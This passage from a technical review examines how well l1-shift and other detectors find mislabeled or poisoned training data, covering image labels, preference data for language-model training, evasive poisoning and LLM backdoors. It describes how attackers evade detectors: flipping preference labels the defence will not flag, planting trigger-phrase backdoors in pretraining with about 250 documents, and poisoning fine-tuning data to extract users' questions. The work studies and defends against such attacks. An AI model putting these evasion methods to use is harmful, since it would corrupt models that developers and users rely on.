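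4. Keep the images with negative scores between −T and 0, where T is the largest cutoff that leaves few enough positive scores between 0 and T.

The same procedure then runs with the two halves swapped.

A correct label usually gets a small negative score, because it fits well and the decoy doesn't. If the actual label is wrong, a random decoy is usually wrong too, and the proof assumes that either is equally likely to fit better. Wrong labels then get positive and negative scores about equally often, so the number of positive scores can be used to estimate how many wrong labels have negative scores. With ten classes, 1,000 negative scores and 19 positive ones, the theorem's bound is (19 + 1)/1,000 divided by 0.4, or 5%. The factor of 0.4 accounts for decoys that happen to be correct and for combining the two halves.

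Wang and colleagues note that the assumption fails once the network has learned a pattern in the wrong labels. If many trucks carry the label "car", the network rates that label as more likely for a truck than a random decoy such as "frog". The scores of these trucks are then negative, and no matching positive scores reveal them. In practice, the method therefore uses as a decoy the label that the network rates as most likely apart from the actual one. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels among the kept images in CIFAR-10, with the method's own estimate in brackets.

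| Errors | SPR | Random decoys | Most likely decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, random | 0.8 | 23.0 (4.3) | 1.3 (5.6) |
| 80%, random | 60.5 | 49.8 (9.5) | 26.7 (19.5) |
| 40%, class pairs | 2.2 | 16.9 (4.2) | 2.8 (4.5) |

Random decoys, which the theorem covers, missed their target by a wide margin in all three cases. The most likely decoys did much better, but at 80% errors the true share still exceeded the estimate. SPR did better at 40% random errors here than in the 2022 paper because it ran with the newer training procedure.

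A cleaner selection of training images doesn't always give a more accurate network. On CIFAR-100 with 80% random errors, about 62% of the images SPR kept had wrong labels, compared with about 55% for Knockoffs-SPR. Yet SPR's network was more accurate, at 38.1% against 30.5%, probably because SPR kept more of the correctly labelled images. These selection tests used only random errors or errors that followed class pairs. The other tests, on images collected from the web, measured only accuracy.

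### When the poison shapes the features

The theorems for linear models take the features as given, and an attacker who changes only labels can't alter those features. But if a network learns its features from the poisoned labels, this attacker influences them too.

Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 cats, 600 of them white, and an attacker relabels 500 of the white ones as dogs. If the features come from a network that was trained without these labels and places white cats among the other cats, the cats form one group with 4,500 correct labels and 500 wrong ones. The incoherence is 0.11, and the wrong labels stand out.

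Now suppose the network trains on the poisoned labels first. It learns to predict "dog" for a white cat, because five out of six white cats have that label. Since its final layer is linear, it has to give white cats features similar to those of dogs. The 500 poisoned images then have small residuals, while the 100 white cats with correct labels have large ones. The list therefore contains the 100 clean images and none of the poisoned ones, much as the extreme row with x = 20 distorted the linear fit. If the attacker had relabelled 500 cats at random, no shared feature would set them apart from the other cats, and the network would have to memorise them one by one, which usually happens later in training.

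SPR's results with class-pair errors are consistent with this. The share of correct labels among the kept images rose during training and then fell, ending at 93.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping earlier in such cases, but an analyst would have to know when to stop.

Knockoffs-SPR splits the rows in half, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the network that produced the features has trained on both halves. It helps more to start with features from self-supervised training, in which the network learns from the images alone, without labels. Knockoffs-SPR does this too. Without this training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.3% to 24.3% with 80% random errors, but by only about two points with 40% errors.

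An attacker who changes only labels cannot influence these initial features. But the network then trains on the labels left in place after the first list, so any poisoned labels that remain can affect the features used for the next list. The attacker could also succeed at the start if white cats already form a separate group, because most labels in that group are wrong. An attacker who can also alter images can manipulate even self-supervised features.

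### Rare errors and deliberate ones

More recent studies directly report how accurate the flags are. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) includes results for Cleanlab, a widely used tool for finding label errors that does not use l1 shifts. With 5% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, Cleanlab caught 93.7% of them, but only 52.9% of the examples it flagged were mislabeled. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it caught 83.4% of the wrong labels, and 25.4% of its flags were correct.

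These precision figures would probably be lower for a small poisoning attack. In the CIFAR-10 test, Cleanlab flagged about 4.4% of the clean images. If that rate and its recall stayed the same with 0.5% of the labels poisoned, about one in ten flagged images would be poisoned. However, *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) found almost perfect detection at low error rates on satellite and aerial data, with precision and recall between 0.4 and 1 across all its tests.

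*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors on images and tables with both planted and real errors. The best results usually came from averaging the network's predictions during training and measuring how far the given label's average score fell below the highest average score among the other labels. This average keeps evidence from before the network memorised the wrong labels. Each detector used the true number of errors to decide how many examples to flag, an advantage that TRIM also had in its tests.

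Label errors that depend on the example are harder to imitate than random ones. The human labels in the SOP experiments contain natural errors of this kind, but an attacker can go further and choose the errors that do the most damage. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) distinguishes such attacks from ordinary label noise and criticises an earlier defence for assuming that every label is equally likely to be flipped, independently of the others. Its own defence trains the model against harmful label changes, and aims to produce a robust model rather than a list of poisoned examples.

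*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) considers an attacker who can change any share of the labels below half after studying the data and, for some attacks, a model trained on clean data. The defender trains several auxiliary models on the corrupted data and uses them to decide which rows to keep or how often to train on each. The attacker must choose the labels before the defender trains these models. The paper does not test attackers who have access to the auxiliary models or optimise against how the defender trains them.

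Such an attacker would be a realistic threat to SPR and Knockoffs-SPR because their code is public. Someone with a copy of the training data could try label changes, run the detector, and submit only the changes it doesn't flag.

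## Experiments on human preference data for language models

Developers train language models partly on human judgements, many of them from paid annotators. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Each comparison is a row whose label has only two possible values, so an attacker can choose which labels to flip but not the size of an error.

A reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is A's score minus B's. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2.2 gives 90%. The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward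 model. It scores an answer by dividing the model's probability of giving that answer by a fixed reference copy's probability of giving it, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant β.

### One shift per comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an l1-penalised shift δ to the margin of every comparison. Their method, R3M, minimises for each pair

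−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

where m is the margin in favour of the answer that the annotator chose. For positive δ, the derivative is −(1 − σ(m + δ)) + λ, which vanishes when m + δ = log(1/λ − 1). A negative shift never helps, because it makes the label less probable and adds to the penalty. The best shift is therefore

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

R3M computes this shift from the current model, takes an ordinary training step with the shifted margin, and moves on to the next pairs.

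The rule flags a pair when its margin is below log(1/λ − 1), which means the model gives the annotator's choice a probability below 1 − λ. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its margin has magnitude 1 minus this probability. For a flagged pair, the shift raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ, so the gradient has magnitude λ however implausible the annotator's choice is. The resulting loss is a logistic counterpart of the Huber loss.

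| λ | Margin below which R3M flags a pair | Probability of the label at that margin | Strongest possible pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −1.4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0% | 1 (ordinary training) |

In least squares, the pull of a false response grows without limit, but in a preference model it stays below 1 even without shifts. With λ = 0.8, R3M reduces the pull of the most implausible label by only a fifth. Reducing it by four fifths would require λ = 0.2, and R3M would then flag every label to which the model assigns a probability below 80%, including many correct ones.

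R3M gives no shift to a flipped pair whose label the model has learned to predict. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain two equally good answers that differ only in length, and honest annotators choose the longer answer in 500 of them. An attacker flips 250 of the other labels, so the longer answer now wins 750 to 250, and ordinary training learns odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. R3M with λ = 0.5 flags the 250 pairs in which the shorter answer won, all of which have honest labels, and flags none of the 250 flipped pairs. This makes the attack more effective, because the flagged pairs now pull with strength 1/2 instead of 3/4, and the learned odds rise to 5 to 1, where the pulls balance again (750 × 1/6 = 250 × 1/2).

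### A guarantee for an empty list

Bukharin and colleagues write that R3M can consistently learn the true rewards and identify outliers if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. Their theorem assumes a finite number of prompts and answers, and bounded rewards and true shifts. If s of the n labels are corrupted, the squared error in the rewards is of order (s + q)/n, where q is the number of prompt–answer combinations. Without corruption it would be of order q/n, so a few wrong labels add little error.

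The theorem averages the loss over all n pairs and sets λ = 1/n. But in the averaged loss, raising one pair's shift reduces the loss at a rate of

(1 − σ(m + δ))/n

which is always less than 1/n, while the penalty rises at a rate of exactly 1/n. No shift ever pays for itself, so every estimated shift is zero. In the table above, which treats one pair at a time, this choice corresponds to λ = 1.

The theorem is therefore about ordinary reward-model training. Its result about the rewards still holds because no single label can pull with a strength above 1. It doesn't support the claim about identifying outliers, because the estimator it describes doesn't flag any outliers.

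The theorem also bounds the average squared error of the estimated shifts, but setting every estimate to zero, which gives an empty list, always satisfies that bound. If no true shift exceeds C, the average squared error of these zero estimates is at most sC²/n. The bound is at least 16e²ᶜs/n, which is larger for every C. Both quantities approach zero as s/n does because nearly all of the true shifts are then zero.

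The experiments use values of λ between 0.1 and 0.9 on the table's scale. R3M flags pairs at these values, but the theorem does not cover them.

### Robots, dialogue and summaries

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on three simulated robots, using labels that they generated from the true rewards with three kinds of error:

- Stochastic errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they fall mostly on close calls.
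- Myopic errors come from giving too much weight to the end of each clip of the robot's movement.
- Irrational errors reverse the pairs with the largest true difference in reward.

R3M was tested at three error rates for each kind of error, and it led to better behaviour than ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations. The irrational errors are the most like an attack. When they affected 25% of the labels, R3M did better than ordinary training, but neither method came close to a working reward. Robots trained with R3M achieved 16% to 26% of the return that the true reward would have given, and robots trained in the ordinary way achieved 8% to 21%.

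Bukharin and colleagues tried nine values of λ and chose the one that gave the trained robot the highest return. In 15 of the 27 combinations the best value was below 0.5, so R3M also flagged pairs whose labels had a probability above 50% under the model. In seven it was 0.1, at which R3M flags every label with a probability below 90%. In the three cases that Bukharin and colleagues examined, wrong labels were much more common among flagged pairs than among unflagged ones. But the λ that gives the best robot may not give a usable list of flagged pairs. Similarly, cross-validation for the mean-shift Lasso picked penalties that were too small for flagging.

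The language experiments used Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned with DPO on two public datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers against those of the model before preference training. R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A simpler method trains a DPO model, drops the pairs with low margins and trains again. It reached 62.6% on summaries but only 55.1% on dialogue, and it took twice as much compute.

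R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain wrong labels and that the summary data may contain more. But the flagged share also depends on λ and on how far the margins have spread during training. They tried values of λ from 0.65 to 0.85, so R3M flagged labels whose probability was below a cutoff between 15% and 35%. If nine out of ten people prefer one answer, R3M can therefore flag the tenth person's honest label.

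To check the flags, they used Claude 3 to judge which answer was better, and its choices matched the annotators' less often on flagged pairs. This would be expected if R3M finds wrong labels, but also if it finds pairs on which people reasonably disagree. They also flipped labels at random, and R3M still outperformed DPO. They knew which labels they had flipped, so they could have counted how many R3M found, but they report only the quality of the answers.

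### What a single label can reveal

Penalised shifts for binary labels predate R3M; Tibshirani and Manning proposed them for logistic regression in *Robust Logistic Regression Using Shift Parameters* (2014). In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested such a fit as a detector of flipped preferences, alongside their own new method.

They also prove a limit on how accurate any detector can be. Suppose an analyst knows the true margin d of a pair, and the label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 10% for a margin of 2.2. Margins slightly above log n are enough to identify all the flips among n pairs exactly. For 20,000 pairs, that means a margin of about 10, or odds of 20,000 to 1, on every pair. If a fixed share of the pairs has margins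 below some constant, the chance of identifying the flips exactly tends to zero as pairs are added.

Rare flips are even harder to identify. If 1% of labels are flipped at random and people prefer the first answer in a pair by 99 to 1, a label favouring the second answer is equally likely to be an honest minority vote or a flip. Flagging such labels would be wrong half the time, even with perfect knowledge of human preferences. In linear regression, by contrast, an attacker's error can be detected if it is large enough compared with the noise.

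Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m)

A pair with w = 1 counts as in ordinary DPO, one with w = 1/2 has no influence, and one with w = 0 has its label reversed. The penalty applies to −log w and levels off, like the nonconvex penalties that She and Owen recommended for outliers in regression. A strongly contradicted pair can therefore lose all its influence, whereas under an l1 penalty it keeps an influence of strength λ.

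One set of simulations flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all on pairs with margins of at least 3.5, where honest annotators err at most 3% of the time. Every method had clean validation data for tuning. The table below includes PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, which mixes each label with its reverse according to a fixed formula. Trimmed logistic regression discards the pairs that fit worst.

| Method | Flipped pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Precision | Error in the direction of the weights |
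|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 shifts | 99% | 34.5% | 19% | 6.9° |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 35% | 6.4° |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 5.4° |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 5.3° |

The l1 fit improved on plain DPO, which was off by 8.6°, but four out of five of the l1 flags were false. Judging by the table for R3M, this is probably because the only way to reduce a flipped label's influence under an l1 penalty is to lower λ, which also flags more of the honest but unlikely labels. With random flips, the l1 fit was almost as accurate as RW-DPO, with a relative error in the weights of 0.393 against 0.381, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference between their lists of flagged labels.

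Precision dropped sharply on a real language model. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons and flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. RW-DPO flagged about 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the clean ones. Its precision was 24%, 40% and 50% at the three flip rates, compared with 10%, 20% and 30% for random flagging. If the flagging rates measured at 10% flips also held at 1%, about one flag in 35 would be correct.

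The trained models nevertheless performed well. With 30% of training labels flipped, RW-DPO won 55.1% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, PLC-DPO won 54.0%, and ordinary DPO won 34.5%. PLC-DPO achieved this even though its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also beat clean-label DPO when no labels were flipped, so at least part of their advantage does not come from finding wrong labels. A high win rate after training on corrupted data is therefore very weak evidence that a method can identify the corrupted rows.

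Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO finds nearly all the flips in a linear model even when a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof assumes that margins grow with the dataset and that the first fit already points in the right direction, and it does not cover the settings they used on the language model. They also show how an attacker can spoil the first fit with a minority of flips, by flipping exactly the pairs where the true model and a false one disagree. The labels then match the false model, so RW-DPO starts near it and stays there.

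An attacker may need to flip only a small share of the labels. If the features point equally often in every direction, two models whose weight vectors are 18° apart disagree on only 10% of the pairs. When the labels are free of noise, flipping that 10% makes the data fit the false model perfectly, and no method could tell them from honest data. The 23.9% threshold for l1 regression is higher because a numerical response shows how large the prediction should be, whereas a preference label shows only the prediction's sign.

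### Flips chosen to steer DPO

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study attackers who choose which labels to flip. They work mainly with log-linear models, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Let v be the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected answer, and z the pair's margin. The gradient of the pair's loss is −β(1 − σ(z))v. After a flip it is βσ(z)v, and the difference between the two is

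βv

The margin cancels, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount whatever the current weights are. An attacker can therefore compute the effect of every possible flip before training begins.

An earlier paper by the same group turned this into a targeted attack. The attacker picks the weights the victim should end up with and computes the total gradient of the clean data at those weights. A greedy search then looks for flips whose gradient shifts add up to the opposite of that total. Training on the flipped data converges near the attacker's weights because the total gradient there is now close to zero.

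The defence, Trim-K, uses the same calculation to remove the K pairs with the largest shifts, βv, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A flip reverses the sign of v without changing its length, so the attacker can't change which pairs Trim-K removes. Trim-K doesn't use the labels, like filters that remove rows with extreme features before a regression, and Yang and colleagues say they don't try to identify the flipped pairs.

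They prove a bound on how far any K flips can move the gradient of the trimmed data from that of the full clean data. It has one part for the clean information lost in trimming and another for the flips that remain. An analyst can compute one version of the bound from the lengths of the shifts, but this version is never better than the corresponding bound for undefended DPO. Without a defence, K flips move the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest lengths divided by the number of pairs, and the computable bound for Trim-K adds other terms to this one. A sharper version uses the actual loss from trimming and can be smaller, but evaluating it requires clean labels.

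In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 (30%) of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and trained a log-linear model on fixed text features. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this model's choices among 100 candidate answers and those of a model trained on clean labels. The penalty keeps the weights close to those of the reference model. rDPO corrects the loss for a known rate of random flips.

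| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest shifts | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K does best in the middle column, where the attacker flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Most of the improvement there came from the penalty, and trimming added a little. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence. Of the 48,000 pairs it removed, 20,232 were flipped, compared with the 14,400 that a random choice would have caught. It also removed nearly 28,000 clean pairs, and about 25% of the remaining labels were still flipped.

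rDPO performed best under random flips but worst under the targeted attack, where it ended up more than three times as far from the clean model as undefended DPO. Its correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Tests using only random flips would not have revealed this weakness.

Removing K pairs also requires a good guess for K. In a smaller study on three datasets with 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing the results with a clean model, which a real defender would not have. For plain Trim-K, removing nothing worked best in eight of nine runs.

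The constant shift also occurs only in log-linear models. In a neural network, a flip's effect on the gradient changes as the weights change, so an analyst can't compute it only once. Yang and colleagues tested a very small network, with eight hidden units, and scored the pairs at the start of training. Trimming again made the targeted attack more damaging without the penalty and somewhat less damaging with it.

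No experiment on R3M, RW-DPO or Trim-K used an attacker who had adapted to the defence. The experiments on R3M and RW-DPO used errors generated by fixed rules. Yang and colleagues used a targeted attacker, but one who targeted ordinary DPO and did not account for trimming. Since the lengths of the shifts don't depend on the labels, an attacker with the data could compute which pairs Trim-K will remove and flip the labels of other pairs only. The theoretical bound covers this attack, but the experiments in the table did not test it.

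### Trimming by fit instead of by features

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) includes a stronger attacker in its theory, one that inspects the data and then rewrites up to a share ε of the comparisons, features as well as labels. The defence looks for the rewards and the subset of comparisons, a share 1 − ε of the total, that together have the highest likelihood. Like TRIM for regression, it alternates between refitting and reselecting, and can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Because the attacker may plant extreme features, the defence first rescales the features with a robust estimate of their covariance and filters out suspicious rows.

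They prove that if the data cover all directions well, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount nearly proportional to ε. The guarantee is about the policy, and the discarded comparisons are a by-product. Trimmed logistic regression follows the same principle without the filtering. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, it produced a very clean list when all the flips were on clear-cut pairs.

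The procedure would fail on the 1,000 pairs that differ only in length. With ε set to the correct 25%, it discards the 250 pairs in which the shorter answer won, although all of them were honestly labeled. The longer answer wins in all 750 remaining pairs, so the learned preference for length grows until it reaches the analyst's limit on the weights.

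## Experiments with poison designed to look normal

None of the attackers in the preference experiments adapted their flips to the detector they faced. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poison to evade detectors, and it got past five common ones.

### Why grouped points pass

In these experiments, the defender trains a linear classifier to separate two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Before training, the defender scores every example with a detector and deletes the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The attacker can add examples amounting to 3% of the clean data, so the defender deletes more examples than the attacker adds. The attacker also knows the clean data, the test set and the training method. Few real attackers would know all this, but Koh and colleagues want defences that hold even if one does.

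| Detector | Examples it removes | Why the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Class centre | Those far from the average of their class | The attacker stays within the allowed distance |
| Slab | Those far from their class average, measured along the line between the two averages | The attacker stays within the allowed distance |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model gains a lot by fitting a group, since fitting one member fits them all |
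| Singular values | Those that lie mostly outside the data's main directions of variation | A large enough group turns its own direction into a main one |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The members of a group are one another's neighbours |

With only 3% poison, the class averages hardly move, so the attacker can work out the limits of the first two detectors in advance. The other three respond to small changes in the data, which makes them vulnerable to groups of poisoned emails. For example, six identical emails each have a fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero, however different they are from the rest of the mail.

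Attackers lose almost nothing by grouping their poisoned examples. For support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues prove that if some set of poisoned examples inside fixed convex limits produces a certain model, copies of two examples, one from each class, can produce it too. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help much, because near-duplicates have nearly the same effect.

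The loss detector is the most similar to an l1 method, since both rank examples by how poorly the fitted model matches them. The attack deliberately causes masking by steering training towards a chosen wrong model, using only examples that this model fits well. Once training ends near that model, the poison has low loss and some clean examples have high loss. An earlier attack without the restriction to well-fitted examples raised the error on the Enron spam data to only 10.0% when the defender used the loss detector.

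The table gives the results with 3% poison, in each case with the detector that limited the damage most.

| Dataset | Clean training examples | Test error without poison | Test error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | little change |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

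Attacks did little damage on the handwritten digits because the two classes are far apart and there are many examples per feature. Earlier work had proved that the class-centre and slab detectors together limit the damage any attack can do on this dataset when there is little poison. So simple filters can be enough on some data, but the spam and film-review results show that a defender can't assume they will be.

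Stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any single example, increased the damage from poisoning when the defender used the class-centre detector. A heavily regularised model is less able to fit both the poison and the clean data, so its errors on clean data increase. The loss detector caught more poison when the defender trained with a different loss function or algorithm from the one the attacker expected. Keeping the details of training private therefore somewhat helps an analyst who relies on residuals, though an attacker can allow for some uncertainty about those details.

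### Poison with correct labels

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, went further by leaving every label correct. Their attack makes a network misclassify one particular image outside the training set. In one example, the attacker wants the network to classify an image of an otter as a Labrador. The attacker slightly alters some training photographs of Labradors, which still look like Labradors and keep that label. During training, the altered photographs together push the network's weights in roughly the same direction as the otter image labelled as a Labrador would.

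An attack that changed 0.05% of the images in ImageNet, by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels in any pixel, fooled a standard network 80% of the time. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the attack changed the accuracy on other images by about 0.1 percentage points.

Since the attacker has changed no responses, the corruption vector is zero in every row. An l1 method that recovered it perfectly would return an empty list. A trusted expert wouldn't help either, because the expert would confirm every label.

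Geiping and colleagues tested whether an outlier filter could find the altered images by their features instead. They altered 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 of its 50,000 images, and averaged the results over six runs:

| Share removed | Poisoned images removed | Poisoned images expected by chance | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 | 252 |
| 20% | 467 | 400 | 533 |

The filter apparently ran only on the class that contained the poison, since it removed totals of just 500 and 1,000 images. In that class, 2,000 of the 5,000 images, or 40%, were poisoned. When the filter removed 500 images, about 50% of them were poisoned, compared with the 40% expected from random removal. That left about 1,750 poisoned images, and in other tests the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with only 500. A defender who didn't know which class was poisoned and filtered all ten the same way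 would have removed about 5,000 images to find the same 248 poisoned ones.

The filter did so badly because, in the network's feature space, the altered images were about as far from the class centre as the clean ones. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that no example has much influence, was the only existing defence that partly worked. Cutting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and this defence doesn't produce a list of suspect examples.

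### A fixed number of documents

Both of these studies measure poison as a share of the training data, which can be misleading for language models. Previous work on poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, attacking a larger model would require far more poisoned documents, because larger models train on more text.

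Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those models wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

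The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not visibly protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in whether the attack worked when Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

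Poison this rare easily satisfies the sparsity assumption of l1 methods. If clean documents are as long on average as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. But sparsity only helps if the poisoned examples have large residuals under the fitted model. For a language model, the closest equivalent of a residual is the loss on a document, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's words.

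The gibberish documents should keep a high loss unless the model memorises them, because no model can predict randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because its effect is easy to measure during pretraining, and did not try to hide it. But if the poisoned documents instead switch to German after the trigger, a model that has learned the switch can predict their German text about as well as any other German text, so their loss is unremarkable. These poisoned documents then fit the model well, like the tagged rows in the earlier linear example.

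Losses recorded early in training might still be unusually high at the first few language switches, but many unpoisoned web pages also change language halfway through.

A detector that caught all 250 poisoned documents and flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones would still flag about 620 clean documents for every poisoned one.

### Filters that look only at the text

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, which should make screening easier. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) considers a company that fine-tunes a model on conversations its users submit. One user wants to extract other users' questions. In each poisoned example, the user asks for a question on some topic, and the answer is an ordinary question on that topic. Training on these examples teaches the model to answer such requests with questions from its training data.

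With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% in one of the models. That model's performance on ordinary tasks changed little.

For the detection test, Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. They ran three anomaly detectors for text, each on the requests alone, the responses alone, and both together, which made nine settings. In a tenth, they used a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example. The anomaly detectors flagged 2% of the examples, which matches the true share of poison.

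Five of the ten settings found no poisoned examples, which the paper describes as "most". The best setting, which applied a detector called CVDD to the responses, had a precision of 37% and a recall of 39%, compared with about 2% for both if examples were flagged at random. The language-model judge had a precision of 1.7%, no better than chance.

The DATE detector, applied to the requests, had a recall of 40% but a precision of only 2%, though this result may be better than it looks. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before scoring, and the figures are consistent with DATE flagging two of five distinct poisoned requests. If many of the 100 poisoned examples shared those two requests, searching the full dataset for them would have exposed much of the poison.

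The poison passed these detectors because each example was a sensible exchange about mathematics, and the harm came only from what the model learned from many such examples. The attacker had not tuned the poison to any of the detectors, none of which measured how an example affected the trained model.

*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) measures effects on a model to find triggers that suit their context. In one of the paper's attacks, the ordinary word "fever" steers a medical classifier towards diagnoses related to hypertension. The paper's filter trains a temporary model and measures how much each word raises the score of the attacker's target class. It then removes the examples in that class that contain the most influential words.

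On two attacks of this kind, with 5% to 10% poison, the filter reduced the attacks' success rate from 69–100% to 25–44%. ONION, an older defence based on words that disrupt natural language, left it at 51–76%. These figures don't measure how accurate the list was. It could contain many clean examples, because an unpoisoned medical record may well mention a fever. The filter also must be given the target class.

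### Influence and known kinds of harm

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, report much better detection in models that summarise documents. Their attackers rewrite some of the summaries in the fine-tuning data in one of four ways: reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact, or portraying a social group unfairly. The detector works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the data, including the poison.
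2. Estimate how strongly each training example influences the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents, and keep the top fifth.
3. Check the summaries in the top fifth for the four kinds of harm, and flag those that fail any check.

The tests covered nine models and six datasets, with 5% to 20% of the examples poisoned. With 10% poisoned, the reported precision ranged from 86% to 96%, and recall from 84% to 94%.

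The top fifth by influence contained only 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, and the later checks can't recover examples discarded at that step. The reported recall therefore seems to count only the poisoned examples within that fifth. If so, the whole procedure found 60% to 80% of the poisoned examples, which is still far better than the filters in Furukawa and Oprea's test.

Thota and Nilizadeh also tested attackers who adapt. When the attackers spread poisoned examples evenly over high, medium and low influence, reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8% and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%. Mixing several kinds of harm in one dataset had a smaller effect.

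Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the amount of poison. At 10% contamination, a precision of 90% and a true recall of 70% mean the detector flags about 0.9% of the clean examples. If those rates stayed the same with 2% poison, as in the crowdsourcing test, about 62% of the flags would be correct. With 0.1% poison, about one flag in 13 would be correct.

The kind of poison probably matters more. Anyone who compares a negative summary with the positive article it summarizes can see the contradiction. Thota and Nilizadeh's checks also match the harms that their attackers inserted. In Furukawa and Oprea's data, the request and the response agree, so none of the four checks should flag them. Ranking by influence on ordinary documents might not help either, since the attack hardly affects ordinary performance. A company that suspected a leak would do better to measure influence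 on the leaked text.

### Tracing one output back to the training data

Measuring influence on a chosen output is another use of l1 regression. Ilyas and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a sparse linear map from the choice of training examples to a model's output. They train a network from scratch on each of many random subsets of the training data and record its output on one target image, measured as the margin in favour of the correct class. For the j-th subset, let fⱼ be this output, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 if it doesn't. The datamodel then solves

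minimise over w:  1/m · Σⱼ (fⱼ − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢsᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where m is the number of trained networks. The weight wᵢ estimates how much including example i changes the output. The same networks can serve for any number of target images, so the analyst doesn't have to retrain for each one.

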